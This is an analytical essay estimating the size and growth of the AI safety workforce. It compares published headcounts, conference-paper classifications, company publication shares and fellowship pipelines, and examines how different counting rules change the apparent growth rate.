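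*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides a separate, partial check. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its definition of safety covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks.

| Year | Papers accepted at the three conferences | Safety papers | Safety share | Share found by Silva and Oduro at ten conferences |
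|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

The shares are very close, but the two classifications are less independent than they look. About 59 per cent of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the same three conferences, and both teams used language models with similar categories. The agreement makes it unlikely that one badly written prompt produced the rise, but it is only weak evidence that a human expert would accept the same papers.

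An expert applying Hilton's rule, which counts only direct work on existential risk, would probably reject many of the 2,328 papers. More than half are about alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards, all of which companies also need for ordinary products. The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

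The dataset's strongest evidence for Ben's objection is its data on who wrote the papers. The compilers searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a language model check each match. They found a connection in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16 per cent) of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to explain the other 84 per cent.

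It would be a mistake to estimate the size of the field by dividing McAleese's total of about 600 technical FTEs by 16 per cent, which would give nearly 4,000. A connection can be a grant instead of a job. Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, some of them presumably by academics who aren't on McAleese's list. Researchers at safety organisations also publish much of their work outside conferences, and many of the unconnected authors may have written only one safety paper. Most conference papers on safety (84 per cent) come from outside the organisations an estimator would think to list, but they could still represent a minority of the working time.

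### What companies publish

Papers could also help estimate how many people work on safety at companies, whose websites rarely show this. Lennart Finke tried using publications in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a version of Google's Gemini model to assign each publication, from its title alone, a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

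The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke had expected Anthropic to do better because of its reputation, but thought its safety work might have stayed the same while its product teams published more.

Readers pointed out that Finke had not included Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. If half of the 86 posts were about safety, another 20 safety posts would raise the share from 50 to 59 per cent. Finke promised a second version.

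Another reader thought that public data couldn't answer the question, because companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share without taking anyone off safety work. Finke acknowledged that a paper in an index and a post on a company's front page represent different amounts of work, and suggested weighting each by its number of authors. That would make the shares more useful, but they would still measure only what a company chooses to publish. A company could double its safety staff and see its share fall if it also began to announce more products.

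The counts also depend heavily on how papers are credited to institutions. In the conference dataset, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead divides credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this measure, from January 2020 to March 2025, leading American universities produced the equivalent of 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, or 14 per cent of their generative AI papers. Leading AI companies produced the equivalent of 255, or 20 per cent of theirs.

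Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety research is moving out of universities and into companies and well-funded non-profits. The paper counts don't rule this out, because companies and non-profits can do a great deal of work that never becomes a paper. But even if the trend is real, universities wrote well over half of the safety papers in that comparison, so it doesn't follow that they now contribute little.

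### From papers to people

The simplest way to estimate the number of researchers from published papers is to count the authors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, did this for twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms, and 9,634 authors whose papers all matched only safety terms.

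Only 1,233 of those authors had two or more papers in the collection, so requiring a second paper cuts the count by seven eighths. Neither figure is a good headcount. The larger one includes a student who helped with one paper in 2020 and then took a job at a bank. The smaller one leaves out anyone who started recently, as well as safety researchers who once wrote a paper that also matched an ethics term.

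To estimate FTEs, we also need to know how many names are on each paper, how many safety papers each author writes in a year, and how much of the author's time goes to safety. The following calculation is only an illustration and assumes values for all three. The three main conferences had 744 safety papers in 2025. At five names per paper, that makes 3,720 names. If each author appears on an average of 1.25 of the papers, there are 2,976 authors. If they spend an average of 30 per cent of their time on safety, that equals about 890 FTEs.

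| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names per paper | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Safety papers per author in the year | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| People | 2,480 | 2,976 | 4,058 |
| Share of time on safety | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| FTEs, from 744 papers | 248 | 893 | 2,435 |
| FTEs, from 1,282 papers | 427 | 1,538 | 4,196 |

The last row uses the 1,282 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences in 2025. The highest result is 17 times the lowest, although none of the assumptions is extreme.

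The number of people is the more reliable part. Roytburg and Miller found 3.2 different authors per paper across their whole collection, close to the 3.3 in the low case. The ratio for a single year should be higher, since authors have less time to appear on more than one paper. About 2,500 people is therefore a reasonable minimum for the three conferences, if the classifier selected the right papers.

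The share of time each author spends on safety is much harder to estimate, and accounts for most of the range. A doctoral student might spend a whole year on one safety paper, while a professor who published fifteen papers that year might have spent a few afternoons on the only one about safety. Each counts as one author. The middle case is fairly close to McAleese's technical total of about 600, but a different guess about time would have put it well above or below that.

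Even with perfect information about its authors, the conference dataset would leave out much of the field. The three conferences accept only 20 to 30 per cent of submissions, and someone whose paper is rejected isn't counted that year. Many safety researchers publish on blogs or in reports instead. The dataset contains only nine papers since 2019 on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. McAleese lists 10 FTEs at Redwood Research under that heading. The dataset also has 34 papers on policy, governance, strategy and forecasting, compared with almost 500 FTEs on McAleese's non-technical list.

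Adding the authors to McAleese's total would also count some people twice, because researchers at Google DeepMind and the university groups on the list write conference papers too. Someone estimating the total could remove the duplicates by checking names against staff pages, then ask a few hundred of the remaining authors how they divide their time. Their answers would narrow the range far more than a better classifier would.

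## Estimates from general knowledge of the field

Many of the figures people quote for the size of the field come from someone who knows it and gives a number from memory, sometimes after a quick tally of the main groups. They aren't based on a list, a database or a set of papers. Most estimates from before 2022 are of this kind, and so is the current figure of "a few thousand".

### Guesses from 2017 to 2022

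McAleese collected several earlier estimates for the 2022 post. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought there were about 30 researchers in 2017 and about 100 in 2022. Vox gave about 50 for 2020, and a presentation in 2021 gave fewer than 100. One forum post from 2022 put the number at 100 to 200, and another put it at about 150.

Most of these figures cover only technical researchers who work on safety full time, whereas the 2022 totals of about 400 also include governance. The 197 technical FTEs in McAleese's named groups are a fairer comparison, and fall just inside the range of 100 to 200.

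Todd reached 100 by assuming about ten groups with about ten researchers each. McAleese's list has 21 named technical groups averaging 9.4 FTEs, so Todd's group size was close to McAleese's average, but he assumed about half as many groups. Todd later told McAleese that his figure was off the top of his head and left out the previous year's growth. By then he was using 300, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

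The estimate of 150 comes from a post arguing that the problem needed tens of thousands of researchers, and a rough number was enough for that argument. Later in the same post, the figure is "around one hundred".

The estimate of 100 to 200 caused more argument. Its author had first written "under 1,000", but early readers said that was far too high. After publication, Gavin Leech called the new figure a serious undercount, because an incomplete list Leech had made two years earlier already came to 300. The author replied that many entries on Leech's list were inflated. The list had 40 people at MIRI, whose research staff page showed 9, and 41 at CHAI, whose entire staff was 24. Leech had included doctoral students in the CHAI count and based the MIRI count on what well-connected people said.

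Leech guessed that about 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project, equivalent to perhaps 350 people working full time. Leech didn't want the second number treated as authoritative, but the two guesses are useful together because few people have estimated both headcount and working time for the same group. They imply that the average person spent a little under 60 per cent of full time on alignment.

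According to another figure in McAleese's collection, 450 of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement were working on AI safety in 2021. That is more than four times the presentation's figure for the same year, even though it covers only one movement. It presumably includes people in governance, operations and recruitment as well as technical researchers.

### The current figure of "a few thousand"

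80,000 Hours cites McAleese's count of 1,100, says it might be too low, and estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks. It gives no list, range or calculation for this figure.

It says 1,100 is too low because McAleese included only organisations that "explicitly brand themselves as working on 'AI safety'". But *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also includes the Leverhulme Centre, the AI Now Institute, CSET and the European AI Office, which all have much broader remits. The count is probably too low, but mainly because it leaves out most independent researchers, includes few Chinese groups and gives small figures for the AI companies.

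The few thousand also work on a wider range of risks. 80,000 Hours notes that not all of them focus on AI systems that might seek power for themselves. Its list of the most worrying challenges, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also includes small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, war between great powers, and the treatment of AI systems whose welfare may matter. A philosopher who studies the welfare of AI systems could be counted among the few thousand, but probably not among Hilton's 400.

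Todd has given a similar figure for misalignment alone. A reader of his newsletter remembered 80,000 Hours giving a figure of 200 in about 2021 and asked whether anyone had counted the people working on each risk. Todd was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations, and he thought many of the other main risks got less attention. His answer rules out 20,000 but doesn't help much in choosing between 1,500 and 5,000. It is higher than the 80,000 Hours estimate of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control, though Todd may have been including policy work on misalignment.

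Other people who know the field give much lower numbers. In *PSA* (2026), Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered researchers at universities or working independently. They considered most other safety work indirect, including capability evaluations, control and policy. A commenter objected that interpretability, red-teaming and better ways to supervise AI systems were also direct work on alignment, and guessed that "a few hundred people" were doing it. They disagreed almost entirely about which work to count, since nobody disputed how many people any group employed.

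### Newer evidence from 2026

Better estimates may exist. Todd said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned some from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events, but had not published them. They were probably still unpublished in April 2026. A writer who gathered everything available on hiring in AI safety that month found no high-quality estimate later than Hilton's from 2023, and asked for a new one covering researchers, advocates, operations staff and leaders. (The writer either missed McAleese's 2025 count or didn't rate it as highly.)

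Most research on hiring has been about which skills are scarce. At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It described the result as "interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

The April 2026 review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and several hundred more would complete governance fellowships. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of all technical fellows did so, the 2026 programmes would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to the field, about three times the number of technical FTEs on McAleese's list.

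That is hard to believe. The reviewer thought MATS was probably better than most programmes at placing people in jobs, and anyone who completes two fellowships is counted twice. But even if only a quarter of fellows found work in the field, it would gain 500 to 625 people. "A few thousand" is therefore easier to defend for the end of 2026 than for 2025. Data on what fellows from the other programmes are doing a year later would be more useful than another guess.

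### Finding the missing people

For a total of 3,000, an estimator starting from McAleese's 1,100 would have to find another 1,900 people. Existing figures supply fewer than half of them, even with generous numbers for most of the groups:

| Group | Possible addition | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at four AI companies | 268 | Olson's tally of 373, minus the 105 on McAleese's lists |
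| Government staff | 250 | Everyone at the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute, minus McAleese's entries |
| Independent researchers | 130 | The 80 people in McAleese's 2022 row, plus about 50 governance scholars |
| Small organisations | 120 | Three dozen missing groups of about 3.4 FTEs, the average among McAleese's technical groups with five or fewer |
| Total | 768 | |

These additions bring the total to about 1,870. The government figure is the most generous because it includes operations staff and officials who work on robotics or health. The number of missing small organisations is an assumption based on a reader's remark that there were dozens.

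The other 1,130 people would have to come mainly from universities and support roles, where the evidence is much weaker. Safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences had at least about 2,500 authors in 2025. Of the 2026 papers, 84 per cent had no detectable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. Applying that share to the 2025 authors gives about 2,100 people whom McAleese probably missed. More than half of them would have to focus on safety to bring the total to 3,000. That seems too many, since most people who write safety papers have written only one. If a quarter of the 2,100 focus on safety, the total would be about 2,400.

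Support staff could account for the rest of the gap, but Hilton's estimate of 800 is too uncertain to use, and nobody has a better number. The April 2026 review puts the number of grantmakers, the people who decide which safety projects get philanthropic money, at only 30 to 60. Some of them may already be on McAleese's list.

Counting people instead of FTEs would also raise the total. At the ratio of FTEs to people implied by Leech's two guesses, 1,100 FTEs would be nearly 1,900 people before any additions. That ratio is probably too low for McAleese's list, which includes many small non-profits where people work on safety full time. 80,000 Hours describes people who focus their work on these risks, which doesn't fit someone who spends one day a week on them.

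A total of 2,000 to 2,500 people has reasonable support. A total of 3,000 is possible if many academics or support staff should be counted, but there is little evidence for 5,000.

People who repeat the figures tend to leave out the uncertainty. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about recruiting people in the middle of their careers, says that "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people" work on existential risks from AI. This makes the two numbers look like the ends of one range, although they measure different things.

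### Comparisons with other causes

A reader of Hilton's 2023 post asked for a similar estimate for at least one other cause, to make the estimate of 400 easier to interpret. 80,000 Hours now compares its estimate of a few thousand people with the staff of The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000.

The comparison is between an organisation's entire staff and a count of specialists. A large conservation charity needs accountants, fundraisers and lawyers as well as people who protect land and wildlife, and Hilton would have called many of those support roles complementary. He thought direct workers made up about 35 per cent of all staff in AI safety. At that ratio, McAleese's 1,100 specialists would have about 2,000 people supporting them, and the whole field would be about as large as the Nature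 Conservancy.

Hilton's ratio is very uncertain, and a correction of this size wouldn't overturn the argument. The Nature Conservancy is a single employer, while the estimates for AI safety try to cover the whole world. 80,000 Hours points out that there are many other environmental organisations. A fair comparison would count the specialists at all of them, and the total would almost certainly be far higher than any estimate for AI safety. The staff figures make AI safety look small, but they aren't enough to tell whether conservation has ten or a hundred times as many people.

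Comparisons with the rest of AI research have a similar weakness. In 2022 Todd compared his estimate of 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) called McAleese's estimate of 300 technical researchers plausible "if we're counting generously", and compared it with at least 100,000 researchers in machine learning and AI, a ratio of about 300 to 1. McAleese thought 100,000 was far too high for this comparison, because most AI researchers don't advance the state of the art. Someone who uses an existing model to sort medical images is doing AI research, but has little effect on how soon more dangerous systems arrive.

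Aschenbrenner also estimated that OpenAI had about 7 researchers on its scalable alignment team and about 400 other people, a ratio of about 57 to 1. But the 400 included staff who did no research, and the 7 did not include people who worked on safety in other teams. McAleese had counted 20 people working on safety at OpenAI a few months earlier, and using that figure lowers the ratio to 20 to 1.

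## How much of the rise from 400 to 1,100 is growth

Most of the rise is probably growth. About 60 per cent of it comes from organisations founded since 2023. Most of the rest comes from older organisations that McAleese hadn't listed in 2022, so some of that part comes from wider counting. Allowing for that, the workforce at the listed organisations grew in three years to at least about twice, and possibly about 2.7 times, its earlier size.

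### An increase without new people

The first increase in the published figures came from a revised estimate. Between August and December 2022, Hilton raised the 80,000 Hours figure by a third, from 300 to 400, but said that the number of researchers had not changed notably.

80,000 Hours later made a similar comparison between its 2022 estimate of about 300 people and a 2025 analysis that put the total at 1,100, and wrote that the number has "clearly grown a lot". The figure of 400 is also an estimate for 2022, and 80,000 Hours had already replaced the lower one. Reaching 1,100 in three years requires annual growth of 54 per cent from 300, or 40 per cent from 400.

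Even the better starting figure is weak evidence of growth, because Hilton's 90% interval for 2022 went up to 1,000, only slightly below the 2025 total of 1,100. McAleese's two lists are more useful because readers can compare them row by row.

### New technical organisations and newly listed ones

The technical total rose from 277 in 2022 to 604 in the revised list of active organisations for 2025. Matching the rows gives this breakdown:

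| Technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations on both lists | 167 | 223 | +56 |
| 4 that closed or left the list | 30 | – | −30 |
| 29 founded since 2023 | – | 238 | +238 |
| 20 older ones not named in 2022 | – | 143 | +143 |
| "Other" row | 80 | – | −80 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | +327 |

The 17 organisations on both lists grew by a third overall, but nearly all of that growth came from Anthropic, which went from 15 to 40, and Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30. The other 15 went from 148 to 153 combined. Some of them may well have grown more than these figures show, since McAleese's 2025 entry for CHAI is 15 lower than in 2022 and a researcher there called the 2025 entry a major undercount.

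The organisations founded since 2023 are the best evidence of growth. Five of them (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce) have 144 of the 238 FTEs. But some of their staff were already in the field. In 2022 McAleese gave Marius Hobbhahn as an example of a student in the "Other" row, and he later co-founded Apollo. His move shifts one person from one row to another without making the field larger.

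The 20 older organisations are harder to interpret. McAleese's list dates Stanford's Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs) to 2018, so its absence in 2022 was probably a mistake. David Bau's interpretability group (12 FTEs) dates from 2022 and may have had only a few members when McAleese made the first list. Groups dated 2022 account for a third of the 143 FTEs. McAleese had already counted some of the people in these groups, because the "Other" row included participants in MATS, which now has its own row.

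### Non-technical organisations

Non-technical work grew more on paper, from 86 FTEs to the 489 in the printed table:

| Non-technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 organisations on both lists | 76 | 166 | +90 |
| 20 founded since 2023 | – | 195 | +195 |
| 13 older ones not named in 2022 | – | 128 | +128 |
| "Other" row | 10 | – | −10 |
| Total | 86 | 489 | +403 |

Among the 12 organisations on both lists, GovAI added the most, from 10 to 40. The Leverhulme Centre had the next largest increase, from 4 to 25, but most of that comes from a broader definition of who counts. CSET's rise from 10 to 20 could have the same cause. Setting Leverhulme at 6 and leaving CSET at 10 would lower the 2025 total for the 12 organisations from 166 to 137, still 80 per cent more than in 2022.

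Three government bodies account for 85 of the 195 FTEs at new organisations. Those jobs didn't exist in 2022, although it is uncertain how many of them are safety jobs. The 195 also includes five people in MIRI's advocacy group, which McAleese dates to 2024, although MIRI itself has existed since 2000.

The clearest cases of wider counting are the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each. Both were well established by 2022, and much of their work concerns the nearer-term problems that McAleese's definition excluded at the time.

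### Growth on a consistent basis

A fairer comparison drops the "Other" rows, which have no equivalent in 2025, and adds the organisations that McAleese missed to the 2022 total. Nobody knows how large those organisations were in 2022, so the result depends on an assumption about their size:

| Size of the missed organisations in 2022 | Technical | Non-technical | Total in 2022 | Growth to 1,093 in 2025 | Growth per year |
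|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | 340 | 204 | 544 | 2.0 times | 26% |
| Half as large | 269 | 140 | 409 | 2.7 times | 39% |
| No staff at all | 197 | 76 | 273 | 4.0 times | 59% |

The true growth is probably between the first two rows. Most of the missed organisations had existed for some time, but few would have stayed the same size while the field expanded. The middle row is close to the published rise from 400 to 1,100 because the people in the 2022 "Other" rows nearly offset the missing organisations.

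Growth could be a little lower if many of those people later took jobs at listed organisations. In the extreme case, all 90 did, nobody replaced them, and the missed organisations were already at full size. The total would then have grown from 634 to 1,093, or 1.7 times.

The lists suggest that non-technical work grew faster than technical work, although one reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought governance was growing even more slowly than technical safety. Even if every missed organisation was already at its 2025 size, non-technical work grew by 34 per cent a year and technical work by 21 per cent. Counting Leverhulme and CSET broadly in both years would lower the non-technical rate to about 28 per cent.

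### Why the published growth rates differ

McAleese puts annual growth in technical FTEs at 28 per cent in the 2022 post and 21 per cent in the 2025 one. Both rates come from back-casts, not from comparing counts made in different years. McAleese took the current size of each organisation, assumed how it had grown, added up the results for each past year and fitted an exponential curve.

In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from its founding to its current size. In 2025 McAleese used a simpler rule and gave each organisation its current size in every year since it began. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010 and listed at 30 FTEs, shows the difference:

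| Year | Constant size | Straight line from 1 FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 1 |
| 2015 | 30 | 11 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |

The constant rule gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in the year it opened. It adds people to the early years without changing the present total, so estimated growth is slower. For the whole technical list, it gives about 50 FTEs in 2010, compared with about 9 under the straight-line rule. Average growth from 2010 to the 2025 total of 604 is 18 per cent a year under the constant rule and 32 per cent under the straight-line rule.

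McAleese's model had about 50 FTEs for 2015, but a reader named Daniel, who remembered the field then, would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and gave DeepMind as the reason. Only five rows on the technical list go back to 2015. They add up to 56 under the constant rule and about 25 under the straight-line rule, which fits Daniel's estimate much better.

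McAleese suggested that straight-line growth might be more realistic, but noted that it would be wrong for an organisation that grew quickly and then levelled off. If a group hired ten people in its first year and none afterwards, the straight-line rule would undercount its staff for most of its history. The rule still seems better for a field where most organisations start with a few people.

The constant rule is also wrong for 2022, for which it gives 386 technical FTEs, while McAleese's direct count that year was 277. Growth to 604 is 16 per cent a year from 386, but 30 per cent a year from 277. (The second rate would be 31 per cent using the 620 in the earlier version of the 2025 post, or 26 per cent using the rounded totals of 300 and 600.) Some of the gap between 386 and 277 comes from organisations that McAleese had missed, but the rule also gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers in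 2022, when McAleese had estimated 15.

For technical work, the first two assumptions about the missed organisations give growth of 21 to 31 per cent a year, which is therefore a more reasonable range than either published rate. The lower end happens to match McAleese's fitted rate of 21 per cent, although the method is different. The reader who compared that 21 per cent with growth of 30 to 40 per cent in work on AI capabilities may have used too low a figure for safety.

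*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a growth rate of "approximately 30%" for non-technical work, but this figure is harder to interpret because it describes linear growth. When a field adds the same number of people every year, its percentage growth keeps falling. Adding 30 FTEs a year is 30 per cent growth for a field of 100 and 6 per cent for a field of 500.

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that "deployed research talent" is growing by 25 per cent a year. If he means the total number of researchers at work, that number would nearly double in three years, but he might mean the number who start work each year. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure.

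### Why publications are a poor guide to growth

In 2022 McAleese expected the number of posts and papers to rise at the same rate as the number of researchers. McAleese based this on Lotka's law, the observation that most contributors to a field publish once and progressively fewer publish two, three or more times. If that pattern holds while the number of contributors doubles, the number of publications doubles too.

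Publications had already grown much faster than that. A study that McAleese later mentioned to a reader counted fewer than 20 new Alignment Forum posts and preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. That is more than a twentyfold increase in five years, while growth of 28 per cent a year would have made the workforce about 3.4 times as large. Safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences then rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, more than fifteenfold.

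Some of this must come from researchers at organisations neither list includes, so the field may have grown faster than the lists show. But it could also come from the same people publishing more, or from many people writing one safety paper each.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

McAleese's 2022 post contains two forecasts for the number of technical researchers. The fitted curve rises from about 200 people in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028. The conclusion gives 300 in 2022 and 1,000 by 2030, which would need growth of only 16 per cent a year.

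The curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and McAleese counted 604, which is 25 per cent more. McAleese calls this an error of about 20 per cent, which is the gap divided by the count instead of the forecast.

The starting point explains most of the difference. McAleese fitted the curve to an earlier version of the 2022 list, whose rows add up to 237 instead of 277. Growth of 28 per cent a year from 277 would have given 581 in 2025, within 4 per cent of the count of 604. That close match is partly luck, because the 604 includes 143 FTEs at older organisations that the model left out. Without them the count is 461, slightly below the original forecast, so it isn't clear whether the technical workforce grew faster or slower than McAleese expected.

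The number of organisations did grow faster than forecast. In 2022 McAleese expected about 20 technical organisations to become 40 by 2029, at 14 per cent a year. By 2025 there were 46, counting only the 17 that remained from the first list and the 29 founded since. This count is firmer evidence of growth than the FTE figures because it doesn't depend on guesses about staff.

Non-technical work grew much faster than 28 per cent a year. In 2024 McAleese applied that rate to all 400 people and got about 580. At the same rate, the total would have reached about 840 by September 2025, well below the 1,100 that McAleese counted then. Nearly all of the difference is in non-technical work, which would have grown from 86 to only about 180 FTEs.

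The forecast of 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 still looks reasonable. The total was 604 in September 2025 and would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2028 if it grew by 21 per cent a year, or in the summer of 2027 if it grew by 30 per cent.

### Whether growth is slowing

In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, one reader thought the last points on McAleese's technical graphs looked more like an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, than an exponential. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't yet include organisations that would start later in the year.

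The founding dates on the list show what the reader had noticed:

| Year | New organisations | FTEs they had in 2025 | Total in the model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 522 | 35% |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 580 | 11% |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 24 | 604 | 4% |

(The 2024 total excludes three organisations with 25 FTEs that closed that year. The ten for 2023 include a Prague research group that was already on the 2022 list.)

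The missing months explain only part of the slowdown. At the same pace, a full year would have brought six or seven new organisations and 32 FTEs, still far fewer than in 2024. New organisations are also harder to find, so a list made in 2026 would probably include several more founded in 2025.

The constant rule accounts for much of the rest. It holds each organisation's headcount fixed, so the total can rise only when a new organisation appears. METR's 31 FTEs all appear in 2023, including anyone who joined in 2024 or 2025. Organisations founded in 2025 have had only a few months to hire, so the latest year will look flat even if the field is growing steadily. The graph therefore can't show whether growth has slowed, and a new count made with the 2025 rules would be much better evidence.

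### What the revisions suggest about missing people

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up. The 2022 model estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 model estimated more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the true technical total would be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the 2025 count, or about 900 to 1,200.

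McAleese attributed the higher figures to the longer list of organisations and the change from straight-line growth to constant size, but didn't say whether an undercount of that size was plausible. The change of rule explains the whole increase for 2016. Under the constant-size rule, the 2022 list gives 110 researchers for 2016 and the 2025 list gives 108, so these figures provide no evidence that McAleese had found more people.

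The reader's explanation fits 2022 better. The older organisations that McAleese added later had 271 technical and non-technical FTEs in 2025. If they had between half that number and all of it in 2022, the first count missed 136 to 271 FTEs, or 37 to 75 per cent of its total of 363. The true shortfall was somewhat smaller because the "Other" rows already included some of these people.

The 2025 count didn't necessarily miss the same share, because McAleese searched more widely the second time and had Kidd's data to work from. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd mentioned about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, while McAleese's 2025 lists have about 110 without duplicates. If the other 40 are small, with three or four FTEs each, they would add about 140 FTEs, or 13 per cent. An undercount of 50 per cent or more would have to come mainly from people whom a longer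 list of small organisations wouldn't include, such as safety staff at the large AI companies, independent researchers, and academics whose work isn't labelled AI safety.
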